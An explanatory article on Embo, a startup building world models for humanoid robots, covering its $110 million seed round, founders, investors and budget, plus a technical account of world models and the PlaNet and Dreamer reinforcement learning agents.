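# Embo: its $110 million seed round and its world models for robots

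## What a world model is and why robot builders want one

Embo is a San Francisco company that builds AI models for controlling humanoid robots. Former Google DeepMind researchers Danijar Hafner and Wilson Yan founded it in 2026. That November, it announced a $110 million seed round (a company's first substantial sale of shares to outside investors).

Embo's plan depends on world models, which are learned models that predict what will happen next in an environment, usually from the present situation and the action a robot takes. Long before the term caught on, motor control researchers wrote of "forward models", which predict what a movement will do to the body and its surroundings (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *World Models for Robotic Manipulation*). A newer hope is that such models can learn from ordinary video, so that nobody has to show a robot every task. In its launch announcement,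 Embo (2026) set itself the goal of robots that work "out of the box in unfamiliar scenarios". This ability is called generalization, which means succeeding in places, with objects or in situations that were absent from the training data.

### The control loop

When a humanoid robot tries to open a kitchen drawer that sticks, its cameras and joint sensors provide an observation: images of the drawer and the hand, plus the angle of every joint. A policy, the part of the system that chooses actions, takes this observation, and often an instruction like "open the drawer", and outputs an action, such as new target angles for the arm and fingers. The motors move, the drawer slides or stays shut, and the sensors provide the next observation. This loop runs at several speeds at once. According to *Can world models unlock general purpose robotics?* (2026), an essay by the venture capital firm BVP,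 a planner works about once a second, a model that picks actions about ten times a second, and the innermost motor control between 1,000 and 10,000 times a second.

Most robot policies learn by copying demonstrations, which are recordings of a task done correctly, often by a person steering the robot remotely (teleoperation). During training, the model receives the camera images and the robot's state from one moment of a recording and predicts the next action. The training program then adjusts the model to reduce the difference between its prediction and what the operator did (Potter, 2026, *How to Train Your Robot*). The best-known policies of this kind are vision-language-action models, or VLAs. Developers usually start with a model already trained on large amounts of images and text, then train it further on robot recordings until it can turn camera images and an instruction into robot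 actions.

Now suppose that every drawer in the demonstrations slid smoothly, but this one sticks. The policy grasps the handle and pulls, as it was shown, but the drawer stays shut and the fingers begin to slip. No recording contains this situation, so the next action is a poor guess, which tends to lead to an even less familiar situation. *World Model for Robot Learning*, a survey by Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), lists such compounding errors among the weaknesses of VLAs that only react to the present observation. Engineers could record people opening sticky drawers, but they would then need recordings of drawers that jam halfway, drawers with child locks, and so on. Embo argues that demonstrations "cannot cover every object or situation". The company has an alternative to sell, but the difficulty is real.

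### Predicting the next state

In symbols, a world model is a probability distribution:

p(s′ | s, a)

The formula is the probability of each possible next state, s′, given the current state, s, and the action, a. Probabilities are necessary because the same pull on the same-looking drawer sometimes opens it and sometimes does not. Hou and colleagues write a longer version, in which the model predicts a series of future states from a series of actions and, if there is one, an instruction.

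Wang and colleagues exclude policies, inverse models and reward models from their definition of a world model, though working systems often combine them. A policy chooses an action based on the observation. An inverse model infers which action would produce a desired change. A reward model only scores how good a state is.

The state s can take several forms. The most obvious is the camera image itself, and a model that predicts images is a video model. But pixels are an inefficient description, because most of them record wood grain and lighting, and none shows directly that the drawer's runner has swollen. Many systems therefore use a latent state, a compact internal description of the scene, usually a list of numbers, that the model learns to compute from its observations. If the latent state draws on several past observations, it can also carry information that no single image contains,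 such as the fact that the drawer has just failed to move. However, as Wang and colleagues note, people find it hard to inspect a latent state for physical mistakes.

The a in the formula matters as much as the s. Action conditioning means making a video model's prediction depend on the action, so that different actions give different futures. A model without it can still produce convincing video. Some invented numbers show why that is too little for a robot. Say a straight pull frees the sticky drawer 20% of the time and a side-to-side wiggle frees it 70% of the time, and that people in the training videos use the two equally often. A video model that ignores actions will learn the average:

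0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.45

A model that doesn't take the robot's next movement as input predicts an open drawer 45% of the time. This matches the videos, but it doesn't help the robot choose a movement because the prediction is the same for all of them. An action-conditioned model, which does take the movement as input, predicts 20% for the pull and 70% for the wiggle. Hou and colleagues call the first model passive and the second controllable, and they regard action-conditioned models as the most important kind for controlling robots.

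To predict more than one step ahead, a program feeds the model's prediction back in as the new current state and repeats the process. The resulting chain of predictions is called a rollout. Errors accumulate along a rollout, so even small error rates matter. A model that predicts a tenth of a second at a time needs 50 predictions for a five-second attempt at the drawer. If each prediction had an independent 1% chance of a serious mistake, about 40% of rollouts would contain at least one (1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39).

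### Three uses of a world model

The least demanding use of a world model is pretraining, which means first training a network on broad data. A network that learns to predict the next frames of millions of video clips has to pick up regularities, such as that a drawer front moves with its handle, or that a drawer stays where it was when a hand slides off the handle. Developers then post-train the same network, meaning they train it further on narrower data or by reinforcement learning, so that it outputs robot actions. They hope it will need fewer robot recordings than a network trained from scratch. The network may never generate a predicted frame while the robot is working. Wang and colleagues observe that some recent systems owe most of their gains to predictive pretraining and little to generating predictions while the robot runs. Hou and colleagues consider it an open question whether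 pretraining on video beats pretraining on images and text at equal scale.

A robot can also use the model to plan. Before touching the drawer again, it proposes several movements, predicts the outcome of each, and carries out the one with the best predicted result. With the numbers above, it would choose the wiggle. In a variant of this method, a video model generates a clip of the drawer opening, and a second model works out which motor commands would reproduce it. That second step is hard. As Vincent Sitzmann, who leads a research group at MIT, told Woods (2026) in *The Revolutionary Implications of World Models*, "pixels don't control a robot".

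Imagined practice asks the most of the model. It is a form of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error, in which actions that lead to more reward become more likely. The reward is a number that scores the result, say 1 if the drawer ends up open and 0 if it does not. In ordinary reinforcement learning the robot would tug at real drawers thousands of times. In imagined practice the policy acts inside the world model's predictions instead:

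1. The program takes a starting state, such as a recorded view of the closed drawer.
2. The policy chooses an action, and the world model predicts the next state.
3. The policy chooses again from the predicted state, and this continues to the end of the attempt.
4. A reward model, or some other score, rates the predicted outcome.
5. The training algorithm changes the policy so that the movements that opened the imagined drawer become more likely.

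No robot moves during this practice, so it uses computing time instead of robot time, and failed attempts don't break anything. Developers can also vary the kitchen, the drawer and the way the drawer jams. Hafner's earlier agents, called Dreamer, learned this way.

Practising inside a world model requires no robot, so the model's errors can go uncorrected. If the training data contain almost no examples of a robot yanking a drawer upwards, the model might wrongly predict that this works 95% of the time. The policy will then drift towards yanking upwards, since that earns the most imagined reward. Reinforcement learning searches for whatever scores highest, so it tends to find the places where the model is wrong. A planner can make the same mistake, but when the real drawer stays shut, the next observation records the failure and the system can try something else. In imagined practice, thousands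 of updates may train the error into the policy before any robot moves. Wang and colleagues therefore warn that a learned simulator may be good enough for ranking policies and still be unsafe for training them.

Embo's announcement describes pretraining on internet video and practice "in diverse imagined scenarios", but does not mention planning. Because of the imagined practice, the company needs more from its world model than a team that uses video only for pretraining.

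An older way to practise without a real robot is to use a physics simulator, a program in which people write the rules of motion and contact by hand. According to BVP's essay, simulators work well for walking, where a foot meets the ground in a fairly simple and regular pattern. Handling objects is harder to simulate. A simulated drawer sticks only if someone has modelled the warped wood, the friction along the runner and the soft pads of the fingers, and has done so for each kind of drawer. Princeton's IROM Lab, which is betting on action-conditioned video models, points out that decades of investment in physics simulation have not produced general manipulation skills. Simulation is still used, however, and *PRIME W0* (2026), a robot model, takes about a tenth of its 10,000 hours of robot training data from it.

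### The shortage of robot data

Language models learned from text that people had already written for other reasons. Potter cites an estimate of some 300 trillion tokens (word fragments) of usable public text, and notes that robotics has no comparable stock, so somebody has to make robot data on purpose. According to *HumanScale* (Ma, Bi and colleagues, 2026), an hour of teleoperation takes a robot, a control rig, a trained operator for the whole hour, a prepared scene and continuing maintenance. Doubling the hours means roughly doubling the robots and the wages. As far as Potter understands, only a fraction of the teleoperation data that companies collect proves useful for training.

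The figures below come from Ma and colleagues, except the third row, which comes from *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* (2026).

| Collection | Hours | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| DROID | 350 | 50 people steering robot arms over 12 months |
| AgiBot World | 2,976 | A fleet of 100 robots |
| *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* | over 3,500 | Two-armed stations costing $8,000 each |
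| All public robot data, generously pooled | about 20,000 | Many laboratories and robot types |
| Egocentric-100K | 100,405 | 14,228 workers wearing camera glasses |
| HumanNet | 1,000,000 | Video of human activity from the web |

DROID averaged seven hours of data per collector over a year. Played end to end, all the public robot recordings would last a little over two years, while HumanNet would last about 114, roughly fifty times as long. Companies also hold private collections. The one behind π0, a well-known VLA, exceeds 10,000 hours, and *Are Foundation Models the Route to Full-Stack Transfer in Robotics?* (2026) puts the datasets for popular VLAs in the tens of thousands of hours. One pooled dataset, Being-H0.5, reaches about 35,000 hours, but that total includes simulated robots. All of these are still far smaller than HumanNet, which is itself only a curated selection of the video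 online.

Human video is also more varied than robot recordings. Ma and colleagues compared samples of about two hours each from a pool of first-person human video and a pool of robot recordings. The robot samples stayed mostly within reach of a fixed workstation and repeated a limited set of scripted actions, while the human samples covered more kinds of places and a much wider range of combinations of actions and objects. This variety probably matters more than the raw hours for a robot that must work in an unfamiliar kitchen, since a thousand more recordings of the same laboratory drawer add little.

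Still, the fifty-to-one ratio overstates video's advantage, because teleoperation data pairs every image with the command the robot received at that moment, while web video has no such commands.

### What video does not record

The most obvious thing missing from video is action labels, which record the action that produced each change. A cooking clip may show a human hand opening a sticky drawer, but it contains no joint angles or motor commands. Without labels, a model can learn that drawers open and what wiggling one loose looks like, but not which commands a particular robot would need to do it.

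Researchers can partly make up for missing action labels. Ma and colleagues estimate the position of the human hand in each frame and convert it into the movement of a robot gripper, which yields approximate labels. Other teams train a model to infer the kind of action that occurred between pairs of frames, and later connect these "latent actions" to real robot controls. *Can World and Action Modeling Benefit Each Other under Unified Causal Training?* (2026) describes this as a complementary route. Many teams mix data sources. *Video-Action Models for Data-Efficient Industrial Manipulation* (2026) combines 218.9 hours of teleoperation, recorded with actions, and 76.8 hours of people doing tasks in gloves fitted with cameras, recorded without action labels and used only for pretraining. Most video of skilled handling shows people, whose movements are easier to convert for a robot with arms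 and hands in the same places. Sitzmann calls this one of the main motivations for building humanoids.

Forces and touch are harder to recover from video. A stuck drawer and a free one can look identical until somebody pulls. The person then feels the resistance through the fingers and wrist, and adjusts the grip before anything visible has happened. The camera records only the consequences, perhaps a hand that jerks or a cabinet that rocks. A model can learn something about force from those, but a light pull on a loose drawer and a hard pull on a stiff one may produce nearly the same pictures. A robot that confuses them will either fail to open the drawer or tear off the handle. Wang and colleagues describe friction, contact and material properties as hard to identify from vision alone. The fastest part of the control loop, which runs a thousand times a second or more, uses force and the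 sensed positions of the joints, not vision.

Demonstrations do not fully solve this either. Potter notes that teleoperators often cannot feel the object they are handling, which limits how well their recordings teach delicate work. A robot with the right sensors can measure force and contact itself, so a company that starts from video still has to collect experience on real machines. Embo plans to do so with a fleet of humanoids. Its announcement does not give the fleet's size or the number of hours it has recorded, and does not mention touch sensors.

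## How Embo was founded and financed

On 23 November 2026 Embo announced a $110 million seed round to buy and staff a fleet of humanoids and to train a large model on internet video. The company has to do both before it has anything to sell.

### From March to November 2026

The technology news outlet The Information reported on Embo's financing in March 2026, about eight months before the company said anything about it. Accounts differ on whether the founders had raised the money by then or were still negotiating. The founding date is also unclear. The Chinese technology journalist 刘 (2026), in *英伟达投了！华人科学家造具身大脑，融资8亿元*, puts it in April, as does *英伟达、a16z投了 具身大脑公司Embo完成巨额早期融资* (2026), a report on the Chinese finance portal 东方财富网. Embo's own announcement gives no founding date.

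The most likely explanation is that the founders were negotiating in March and set up the company in April. Hafner was free to do so, since GetPodcast's *Danijar Hafner on Dreamer v4*, a podcast listing that was online by March, says he was at Google DeepMind "until recently". Founders often talk to investors before a company has properly begun. The Information reported, for example, that the former Nvidia researcher Joel Jang founded Dream Labs, another world-model startup, and discussed a first round of tens of millions of dollars within the same month. Hafner and Yan may well have had firm promises by the end of March. But if the April date refers to the company's legal creation, the company had no shares to sell before then, so the money described as "raised" can only have been promised.

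It is also unclear when Embo received the money. It had the money by the November announcement at the latest, but startups often wait months before they publicise a round. About a week after the announcement, Embo made public Cortex, its first robot model, which it can hardly have developed in that time. So Embo probably had a good part of the money well before November.

In the meantime, the company was only partly secret. By May the recruiting site Standout had a profile of Embo that named both founders and described world models for humanoids that would work "out of the box in new environments". In September *MIT Technology Review* profiled Hafner. AInauten's *This AI entrepreneur is developing agents that can plan ahead for the unexpected* reproduces the opening lines, in which the reporter visits a sparsely furnished office in San Francisco's SoMa district with no name on the door and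 one other person present. Embo was "still in stealth mode", meaning it was working without publicity. Two months later the company wrote of "our humanoid fleet". In September the robots may have been elsewhere, few in number or yet to arrive.

### The founders and the team

Hafner is chief executive. 刘 says he spent ten years at Google DeepMind, but judging by Hafner's website, that figure includes his time as a student. He interned for six years at Google Brain, then Google's other large AI laboratory, and earned a doctorate at the University of Toronto, spending part of it as a visiting student at UC Berkeley. His last post at DeepMind was staff research scientist. He invented the Dreamer agents, and *MIT Technology Review* named him one of its 35 Innovators Under 35 for 2026.

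Hafner groups his research into three areas, and Embo needs all of them. The first is world models. The second is temporal abstraction, which means breaking a long task into subgoals and then working out the small movements that reach each one. A robot that clears a kitchen table needs something like this because the job takes minutes and its motors need new commands many times a second. The third is objectives that let an AI system improve without human input, for instance by choosing its own goals to practise. These objectives matter for imagined practice because somebody or something has to score the attempts, and people cannot write a separate scoring rule for every object in every home.

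Yan is chief technology officer. He joined DeepMind after a doctorate at UC Berkeley. According to 刘, he has also worked at Meta and elsewhere in Google. He created VideoGPT, an early video generator that compresses clips into tokens and predicts them one after another, much as a language model predicts words. 刘 also credits him with the first model that could take in a million tokens at once. At DeepMind he worked on scaling up world models for decision-making.

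Long inputs matter more for a robot than the million-token figure may suggest. If a model turns each camera frame into 256 tokens and receives ten frames a second, it takes in 2,560 tokens a second, so a million tokens cover about six and a half minutes. A million tokens of text would fill several long novels. Embo presumably means this when it says that language models don't handle "the information density of streaming video".

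Before starting Embo, the two founders wrote the Dreamer 4 paper with Timothy Lillicrap. Dreamer 4, the latest agent in the Dreamer series, learned inside a world model trained on recorded video, which is close to what Embo now wants to do with robots.

Embo does not name the rest of its team, but says they come from DeepMind, Berkeley, MIT, Meta Superintelligence Labs (Meta's main AI research division) and the group behind Cosmos, Nvidia's family of world models for robots and vehicles. Embo also claims some credit for Diffusion Forcing, a method that trains a model to remove noise from sequences whose frames have different amounts of it. A model trained this way can keep recent frames sharp while it works out future frames that are still noisy, which is useful for predicting long videos.

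Embo adds that its team has "developed the infrastructure to train multimodal models across 70,000 GPUs", the chips on which companies train large models. This work, done at earlier employers, is evidence that some of the staff know how to run training on a very large scale, which few people do. No one has reported that Embo itself owns or rents 70,000 GPUs, and its wording doesn't make clear whether a single model ever used all of them.

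### Investors and terms

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) led the round. The lead investor normally negotiates the price and invests the most. Embo also lists Khosla Ventures, DST Global, Nvidia and unnamed "other strategic investors". According to the Chinese reports, Nvidia invested through its venture arm, NVentures. 东方财富网 also lists a firm called Striker, which Embo does not mention. Striker may be one of the unnamed investors, but the evidence that it took part is weaker than for the others.

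The Chinese reports agree that the seed round was $110 million but differ on the amount in yuan. On the same day, 刘 gave 860 million and 东方财富网 gave 733 million, so at least one conversion is wrong.

No sound source gives a valuation, which means that nobody outside the deal can say how much of the company the investors received. The arithmetic is simple once either number is known:

valuation after the round = money raised ÷ share of the company sold

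The size of the round isn't enough to calculate Embo's valuation without knowing what share the investors bought. For illustration, the company would be worth $550 million after the round if they bought 20%, and $1.1 billion if they bought 10%.

Nvidia has a second interest in the deal. It sells the GPUs that companies like Embo train on, so it gains if the market for robot models grows, whether or not Embo's approach succeeds. Nvidia's robotics team publicly congratulated Embo on the announcement, as did Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner whose startup, AMI Labs, also builds world models. LeCun has argued for world models for years, and his comment was a social media remark about robot world models in general, though 刘 presents it as strong support.

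### One model, three stages

Embo describes its product as "one unified model", which it will train in three stages. The company has not published the architecture, the size of the model or the amount of data.

1. Embo pretrains the model from scratch on internet video.
2. Embo fine-tunes the model on recordings from its own humanoids, which include motor commands.
3. Embo post-trains the model by reinforcement learning.

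Training "from scratch" is the most ambitious part of the first stage. Embo gives up the head start that most vision-language-action models get from earlier training on images and text, but it can design the network for video and fast motor control without working around choices made for text. Whether this is a good trade depends partly on how much a robot gains from video prediction compared with image-text training, which Hou and colleagues treat as an open question.

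刘 writes that Embo will use robot demonstrations as well as video in the first stage, pretraining, while Embo's announcement mentions only video for that stage. Pretraining on some robot recordings would let the model learn early how a robot's commands change the scene (action conditioning). Otherwise, it has to learn this almost entirely in the second stage, from a much smaller set of recordings. Embo's announcement is the more authoritative source, but it summarises the method in a few paragraphs and may well have left something out.

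The imagined practice probably belongs to the third stage, reinforcement learning. Embo promises such practice in one paragraph of the announcement and lists reinforcement learning as the last step in another. It does not rule out reinforcement learning on real robots too, and it does not explain how it will score the attempts.

The stages depend on one another more than their order suggests. After pretraining, the model may be able to predict what it looks like when a person wiggles the sticky drawer loose, but not what happens when this particular humanoid turns its wrist by five degrees while pulling. It can only learn that from the fleet's recordings. If the fleet has rarely pulled at anything that was stuck, the imagined practice will be unreliable just where the robot needs it. Internet video can partly make up for this by narrowing down what drawers plausibly do, but the amount and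 variety of the humanoid data still limit how far the third stage can be trusted.

### The lead investor's case

In a note called *Investing in Embo*, Justine Moore, Raghu Raghuram and Matt Bornstein explain why Andreessen Horowitz, the lead investor, backed the company. Embo has already committed itself to one kind of model, but they concede that it is still an open question which kind is right for robots.

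a16z has also backed Mind Robotics, which puts robots into factories and takes a rather different approach. In *Investing in Mind Robotics*, the firm writes that it expects success for teams that combine "intelligence, hardware, and deployment" in a single industrial platform, and that robotics is only beginning to enter its "compounding phase". Raghuram worked on that deal as well. Embo has the intelligence and some robots to train it with, but it has announced no customers and no robot of its own design. A venture firm can back both companies because it needs only one of them to do very well, so its investment in Embo is weak evidence that it thinks Embo's method will beat the alternatives.

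Investors in this field tend to share a broader argument that Rob Toews of Radical Ventures made when his firm led a round in Generalist AI, a competitor of Embo. He writes that knowledge work accounts for less than half of the world economy and that most human labour still takes place in the physical world. He argues that general-purpose robotics is now where language models were a few years ago, and that a new company can still supply the "horizontal intelligence layer", meaning one model that many robot makers use for many jobs.

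The weakest part of this argument is the comparison with language models, which improved fairly predictably with more data and computing. Robotics has no equivalent of their ready-made text. Embo argues that internet video can serve instead, with the fleet and the imagined practice filling in what video leaves out. If that is right, the comparison holds and an early lead in training large video models could be very valuable. If video mainly teaches a robot what things look like, Embo will be back to collecting robot data by the hour, and companies with more robots will have the advantage. Even a good general model may also need months of adjustment for each factory, in which case much of the profit could go to the companies that do the adjusting.

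### What $110 million buys

Computing is the easiest cost to estimate. At an assumed price of $2.50 to rent one GPU for one hour, the whole round buys:

$110,000,000 ÷ $2.50 = 44 million GPU-hours

This is enough to run about 5,000 GPUs continuously for a year (8,760 hours). On the 70,000 GPUs that the team's earlier software could manage, the money would last 26 days. It would last 33 days at $2 per GPU-hour and about 16 at $4.

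Embo cannot spend everything on GPUs, of course. The announcement contains no budget, so the following one is invented, and covers two years.

| Item | Assumption | Cost over two years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers and engineers | 40 people at $500,000 a year | $40 million |
| Humanoids | 50 at $100,000 each | $5 million |
| Robot operators | 50 people at $80,000 a year | $8 million |
| Rent, repairs and everything else | A lump sum | $7 million |
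| Computing | What is left | $50 million |

The $50 million pays for 20 million GPU-hours, or about 1,100 GPUs running continuously for the two years. Researchers use much of their computing on small experiments and failed attempts. If a third of the GPU-hours go to the main pretraining run, it could use 5,000 GPUs for about eight weeks. Embo could then afford one serious attempt at training its model from scratch, and perhaps a second if it cut back elsewhere, but it would have to raise more money before a third attempt.

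The robot side of this budget looks surprisingly cheap. If each of the 50 humanoids recorded four hours a day, 250 days a year, the fleet would produce 100,000 hours in two years, at roughly $130 an hour for robots and operators. That is five times the 20,000 or so hours in all public robot collections. Four hours a day is optimistic because the robots fall over and break, and Potter's remark that only a fraction of such recordings proves useful applies here too. If one hour in five were useful, Embo would have about as many useful hours as the public collections have in total, though all of them would come from its own robots. Even the full 100,000 hours would be a tenth of the human video in HumanNet.

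The $110 million is enough for Embo to test its plan properly, with a big pretraining run and a respectable amount of humanoid data, though it can't win by outspending competitors.

### Other companies' rounds

Several companies with more money are working on the same problem. Sacra's *AMI Labs* puts that company's seed round at $1.03 billion, on a valuation of about $4.5 billion. Rhoda AI announced a $450 million Series A on the same day in March, according to Robotics 24/7's *Rhoda AI exits stealth mode with $450M Series A* (2026). Rhoda's method is broadly similar to Embo's. Its system predicts future visual states and converts them into robot actions in real time, according to Remix Reality's *Rhoda AI Raises $450M And Launches Video-Driven Robot Intelligence Platform* (2026). The table also includes Genesis AI, whose round was almost the same size as Embo's, and Generalist AI. Series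 A and Series B are the rounds that usually follow a seed round.

| Company | Date | Sum | Technical approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis AI | July 2025 | $105 million (seed) | A general robot model that relies heavily on simulated data |
| AMI Labs | March 2026 | $1.03 billion (seed) | World models that predict latent states instead of pixels |
| Rhoda AI | March 2026 | $450 million (Series A) | Video prediction converted into robot actions |
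| Generalist AI | June 2026 | $400 million (Series B) | One general model for many kinds of robot |
| Embo | November 2026 | $110 million (seed) | Video pretraining, humanoid data and imagined practice |

Another company, Veeda, raised $90 million in August 2026, and The Information reported that One World AI, founded by the New York University professor and DeepMind researcher Sherry Yang, was talking to investors about raising $100 million. First rounds of about $100 million therefore seem to have become fairly ordinary for well-known researchers in this field, and Embo's was unusual mainly by the standards of other industries.

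AMI Labs raised more than nine times as much as Embo, but that is a poor guide to the quality of its technology, since Sacra describes AMI Labs as still doing fundamental research in March 2026. AMI Labs also plans to serve industrial process control, wearable devices and healthcare as well as robots, so investors were paying for a share of more possible markets. LeCun's reputation no doubt helped it raise money too.

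The investors also overlap. Nvidia put money into both AMI Labs and Embo, and Khosla Ventures into both Rhoda AI and Embo. These firms are spreading their bets over methods that may turn out to be rivals, and they can do so because the possible reward is so large. Suppose again that Embo's investors own 20% of it, and that success would make the company worth $50 billion. Their stake would then be worth $10 billion, and the chance of success at which they break even is:

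$110 million ÷ $10 billion = 1.1%

The real threshold is higher because the calculation ignores the years investors would have to wait and the later rounds that would shrink their share. Still, investors could rationally pay $110 million even if they thought Embo would probably fail. The round is evidence that well-informed people consider the plan possible and expect a general robot model to be enormously valuable, but it is little evidence that the plan works.

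The fashion for world models may also have helped Embo raise money. TinyFish's *Thursday, March 12* reports that in March AMI's own chief executive predicted that within six months every company would call itself a world-model company to raise money. Embo doesn't fit this prediction well, since Hafner published a method for planning with a learned model of images in 2019, when the label had little value to investors, but a fashion can also raise the price of genuine work.

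The company was only just starting in the spring, so investors had mostly that research record to examine. AInauten, commenting on the September profile, described a startup with "no product, no benchmark" and research that had shown its strengths mainly in games and simulations. That description of the research is fair, although Hafner had also tried the method on physical robots, including one that learned to walk in about an hour.

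## The Dreamer agents, from simulated control to real robots

Dreamer is a series of reinforcement learning agents that learn a world model from their own experience and improve their policies inside it. Hafner and several co-authors built the first three versions between 2019 and 2023, mostly for video games and simulated bodies. Wu, Escontrela and colleagues, including Hafner as a joint lead author, ran the second version on four physical robots in *DayDreamer* (2022). That study is the direct precedent for the imagined practice in Embo's plan.

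### PlaNet, a world model without a policy

Dreamer grew out of an agent called PlaNet. In *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*, Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018) tested PlaNet on six simulated control tasks, such as swinging up a pole on a cart or making a figure stand up and walk. PlaNet received only 64-by-64-pixel images. It had no policy and chose every action by searching through the predictions of its world model.

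The world model was a recurrent state-space model, a design that Dreamer kept through its third version. Its latent state has two parts. The first, h, is a memory that a neural network computes from the previous latent state and action. The second, z, is a random sample from a probability distribution that the model predicts. In the sticky drawer example, h would hold the failed pull, and z would represent the uncertainty about the next one.

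Both parts proved necessary. With h alone, the model can predict only one future, and the search easily finds and exploits its mistakes. When the researchers removed z, PlaNet did not learn at all. With z alone, the model has trouble retaining information for more than a few steps, because it redraws the whole state each time.

To choose one action, PlaNet sampled 1,000 candidate sequences of 12 actions, predicted the total reward of each, and kept the best 100. It then sampled 1,000 new sequences similar to those, and ran ten rounds in all, so each decision required 120,000 predicted steps. PlaNet carried out only the first action of the resulting plan, then searched again using the new image.

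The world model let PlaNet learn from far fewer episodes (attempts at the task). After 1,000 episodes, PlaNet scored 662 on making a cheetah-like body run, while D4PG, then one of the best agents without a world model, scored 524 after 100,000. On a task that involved spinning an object with a finger, however, PlaNet scored only 700 against D4PG's 985. Its search was also slow and did not count rewards more than 12 actions ahead.

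### The Dreamer loop

Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2019), in *Dream to Control*, kept PlaNet's world model and replaced the search with two more neural networks. The actor is the policy, and its input is a latent state. The critic estimates the return from a latent state, meaning the sum of all future rewards, with later rewards counting for less. Dreamer then learns in a loop:

1. The agent acts in the environment, at first randomly, and the program stores every image, action and reward.
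2. The program draws short sequences from this store and trains the world model on them.
3. An encoder network turns the stored moments into latent states. From each one, the actor and the world model produce an imagined rollout of about 15 steps, with a predicted reward at every step.
4. The program trains the critic to predict the return of these rollouts.
5. It trains the actor to favour the actions that led to higher returns.
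6. The agent acts in the environment again with the improved actor, which adds new experience to the store, and the loop continues from step 2.

Each rollout is short and starts from a stored moment, so the world model never has to predict very far from something that really happened. The rollouts contain latent states instead of images, and these states take up so little memory that one GPU can process thousands of rollouts at once.

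The change improved both speed and performance. On 20 simulated control tasks, Dreamer averaged 823 points after 5 million steps, compared with 332 for PlaNet and, after 100 million steps, 786 for D4PG. Dreamer took about 3 hours to train per million steps, while PlaNet took 11. The critic was essential on tasks where the reward comes late, because without it the actor learned only behaviour that brought rewards within the rollout.

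### Training the world model

The formulas below follow the third version, which Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, published in *Nature*. A loss is a number that training tries to reduce. At every time step t, the world model's loss has three parts:

loss = prediction loss + dynamics loss + 0.1 × representation loss

The prediction loss measures how well the latent state describes what was really there:

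prediction loss = −log p(xₜ | hₜ, zₜ) − log p(rₜ | hₜ, zₜ) − log p(cₜ | hₜ, zₜ)

Here xₜ is the observation, rₜ is the reward, and cₜ records whether the episode continues. Each term is large if the model gave a low probability to what happened. The first, the reconstruction term, requires a decoder network to rebuild the camera image from the latent state, so the latent state must contain most of what the image shows. The second term does the same for the reward, which the program later needs to score imagined attempts.

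The other two losses keep predicted and observed states close. The model has two ways of arriving at z. The encoder, q, uses the new image, while the dynamics predictor, p, has to guess z from the memory h alone. During imagined practice there is no new image, so only the guess is available, and practice is useless if the guesses differ much from what the encoder would have produced. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, measures the gap between the two distributions. Suppose one variable in z records whether the drawer is open. The encoder sees the image and gives "open" a probability of 90%, but the dynamics predictor had given it 50%. The gap is:

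0.9 × ln(0.9 ÷ 0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 ÷ 0.5) ≈ 0.37

The unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. If z had 32 such variables, all equally far off, the total gap would be about 12 nats. The two losses are:

dynamics loss = max(1, KL[sg(q) ‖ p])

representation loss = max(1, KL[q ‖ sg(p)])

The symbol sg, for "stop gradient", means that training does not change that part. The dynamics loss therefore changes only the guess and moves it towards the encoder's output. The representation loss changes only the encoder and makes its states easier to predict. It has a tenth of the dynamics loss's weight because the guesses are poor early in training, and an encoder that adapted to them too much would lose useful information. In the extreme case, z would contain nothing and so be perfectly predictable. The "max(1, …)" also guards against this loss of information by switching both losses off once the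 gap is below 1 nat.

### A three-step imagined return

The critic needs a target to learn from. Adding up the rewards in a rollout would ignore everything after its last step, while relying on the critic's own estimate of the next state would build on guesses that may be wrong. Dreamer mixes the two in a quantity called the λ-return (lambda-return), which the program computes backwards from the end of the rollout:

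Vₜ = rₜ + γ × [(1 − λ) × v(sₜ₊₁) + λ × Vₜ₊₁]

Here, s is the latent state (h and z together), v(s) is the critic's estimate, and γ is the discount, which makes later rewards count for less. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the rest of the rollout gets relative to the critic's estimate. No rollout remains at the final state, so V there is the critic's estimate.

In an invented example, the robot wiggles the sticky drawer for two steps and pulls it open on the third, which earns a reward of 1. It could then take out a spoon for another reward, but the rollout ends before that. γ is 0.9 and λ is 0.8. The critic's estimates are 0.8 for the second state, 1.2 for the third and 0.5 for the final one, where only the spoon reward remains.

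| Step | Reward | Calculation | λ-return |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of rollout | none | critic's estimate | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 + 0.9 × (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.50) | 1.45 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × (0.2 × 1.2 + 0.8 × 1.45) | 1.26 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 1.26) | 1.05 |

The discounted rewards inside the rollout total only 0.81 (0.9 × 0.9 × 1). Much of the remaining 0.24 comes from the spoon, which the robot never reached in the imagined rollout. A 15-step rollout can therefore teach behaviour that earns its reward after the rollout ends.

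Suppose the critic had valued the first state at 0.70. Training now moves that estimate towards 1.05. The actor's loss uses the same difference:

actor loss = −(Vₜ − v(sₜ)) × log π(aₜ | sₜ) − η × entropy

Here π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability the actor gave to the action it took. The difference is +0.35, so reducing the loss makes the wiggle more likely. A straight pull with a return of 0.40 would have a difference of −0.30 and become less likely. The entropy term, which has a small weight η, rewards the actor for keeping some variety in its actions, so it continues to explore.

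Neither the actor nor the critic can change the world model during this practice. Wu and colleagues explain that letting them change it would make its predictions too optimistic, since the easiest way to earn more imagined reward would be to change the imagined world. The actor can still exploit mistakes already in the model.

### From Atari to 150 tasks

The first Dreamer worked mainly on simulated bodies with continuous movements. In *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models*, Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2020) made two changes so that the second version could play Atari games. They replaced the continuous numbers in z with 32 variables that each take one of 32 values, and they trained the dynamics predictor faster than the encoder. The discrete variables did better than continuous ones on 42 of 55 games and worse on 8. The researchers did not know why, but one of their guesses was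 that discrete values suit sudden changes, such as an enemy vanishing from the screen.

DreamerV2's median score was 215% of a professional player's, on a scale where random play scores zero. Over ten days of training on one GPU, the agent received 50 million real inputs and practised on 468 billion imagined states, more than 9,000 for every real input. It also learned to make a simulated humanoid stand up and walk, using only images.

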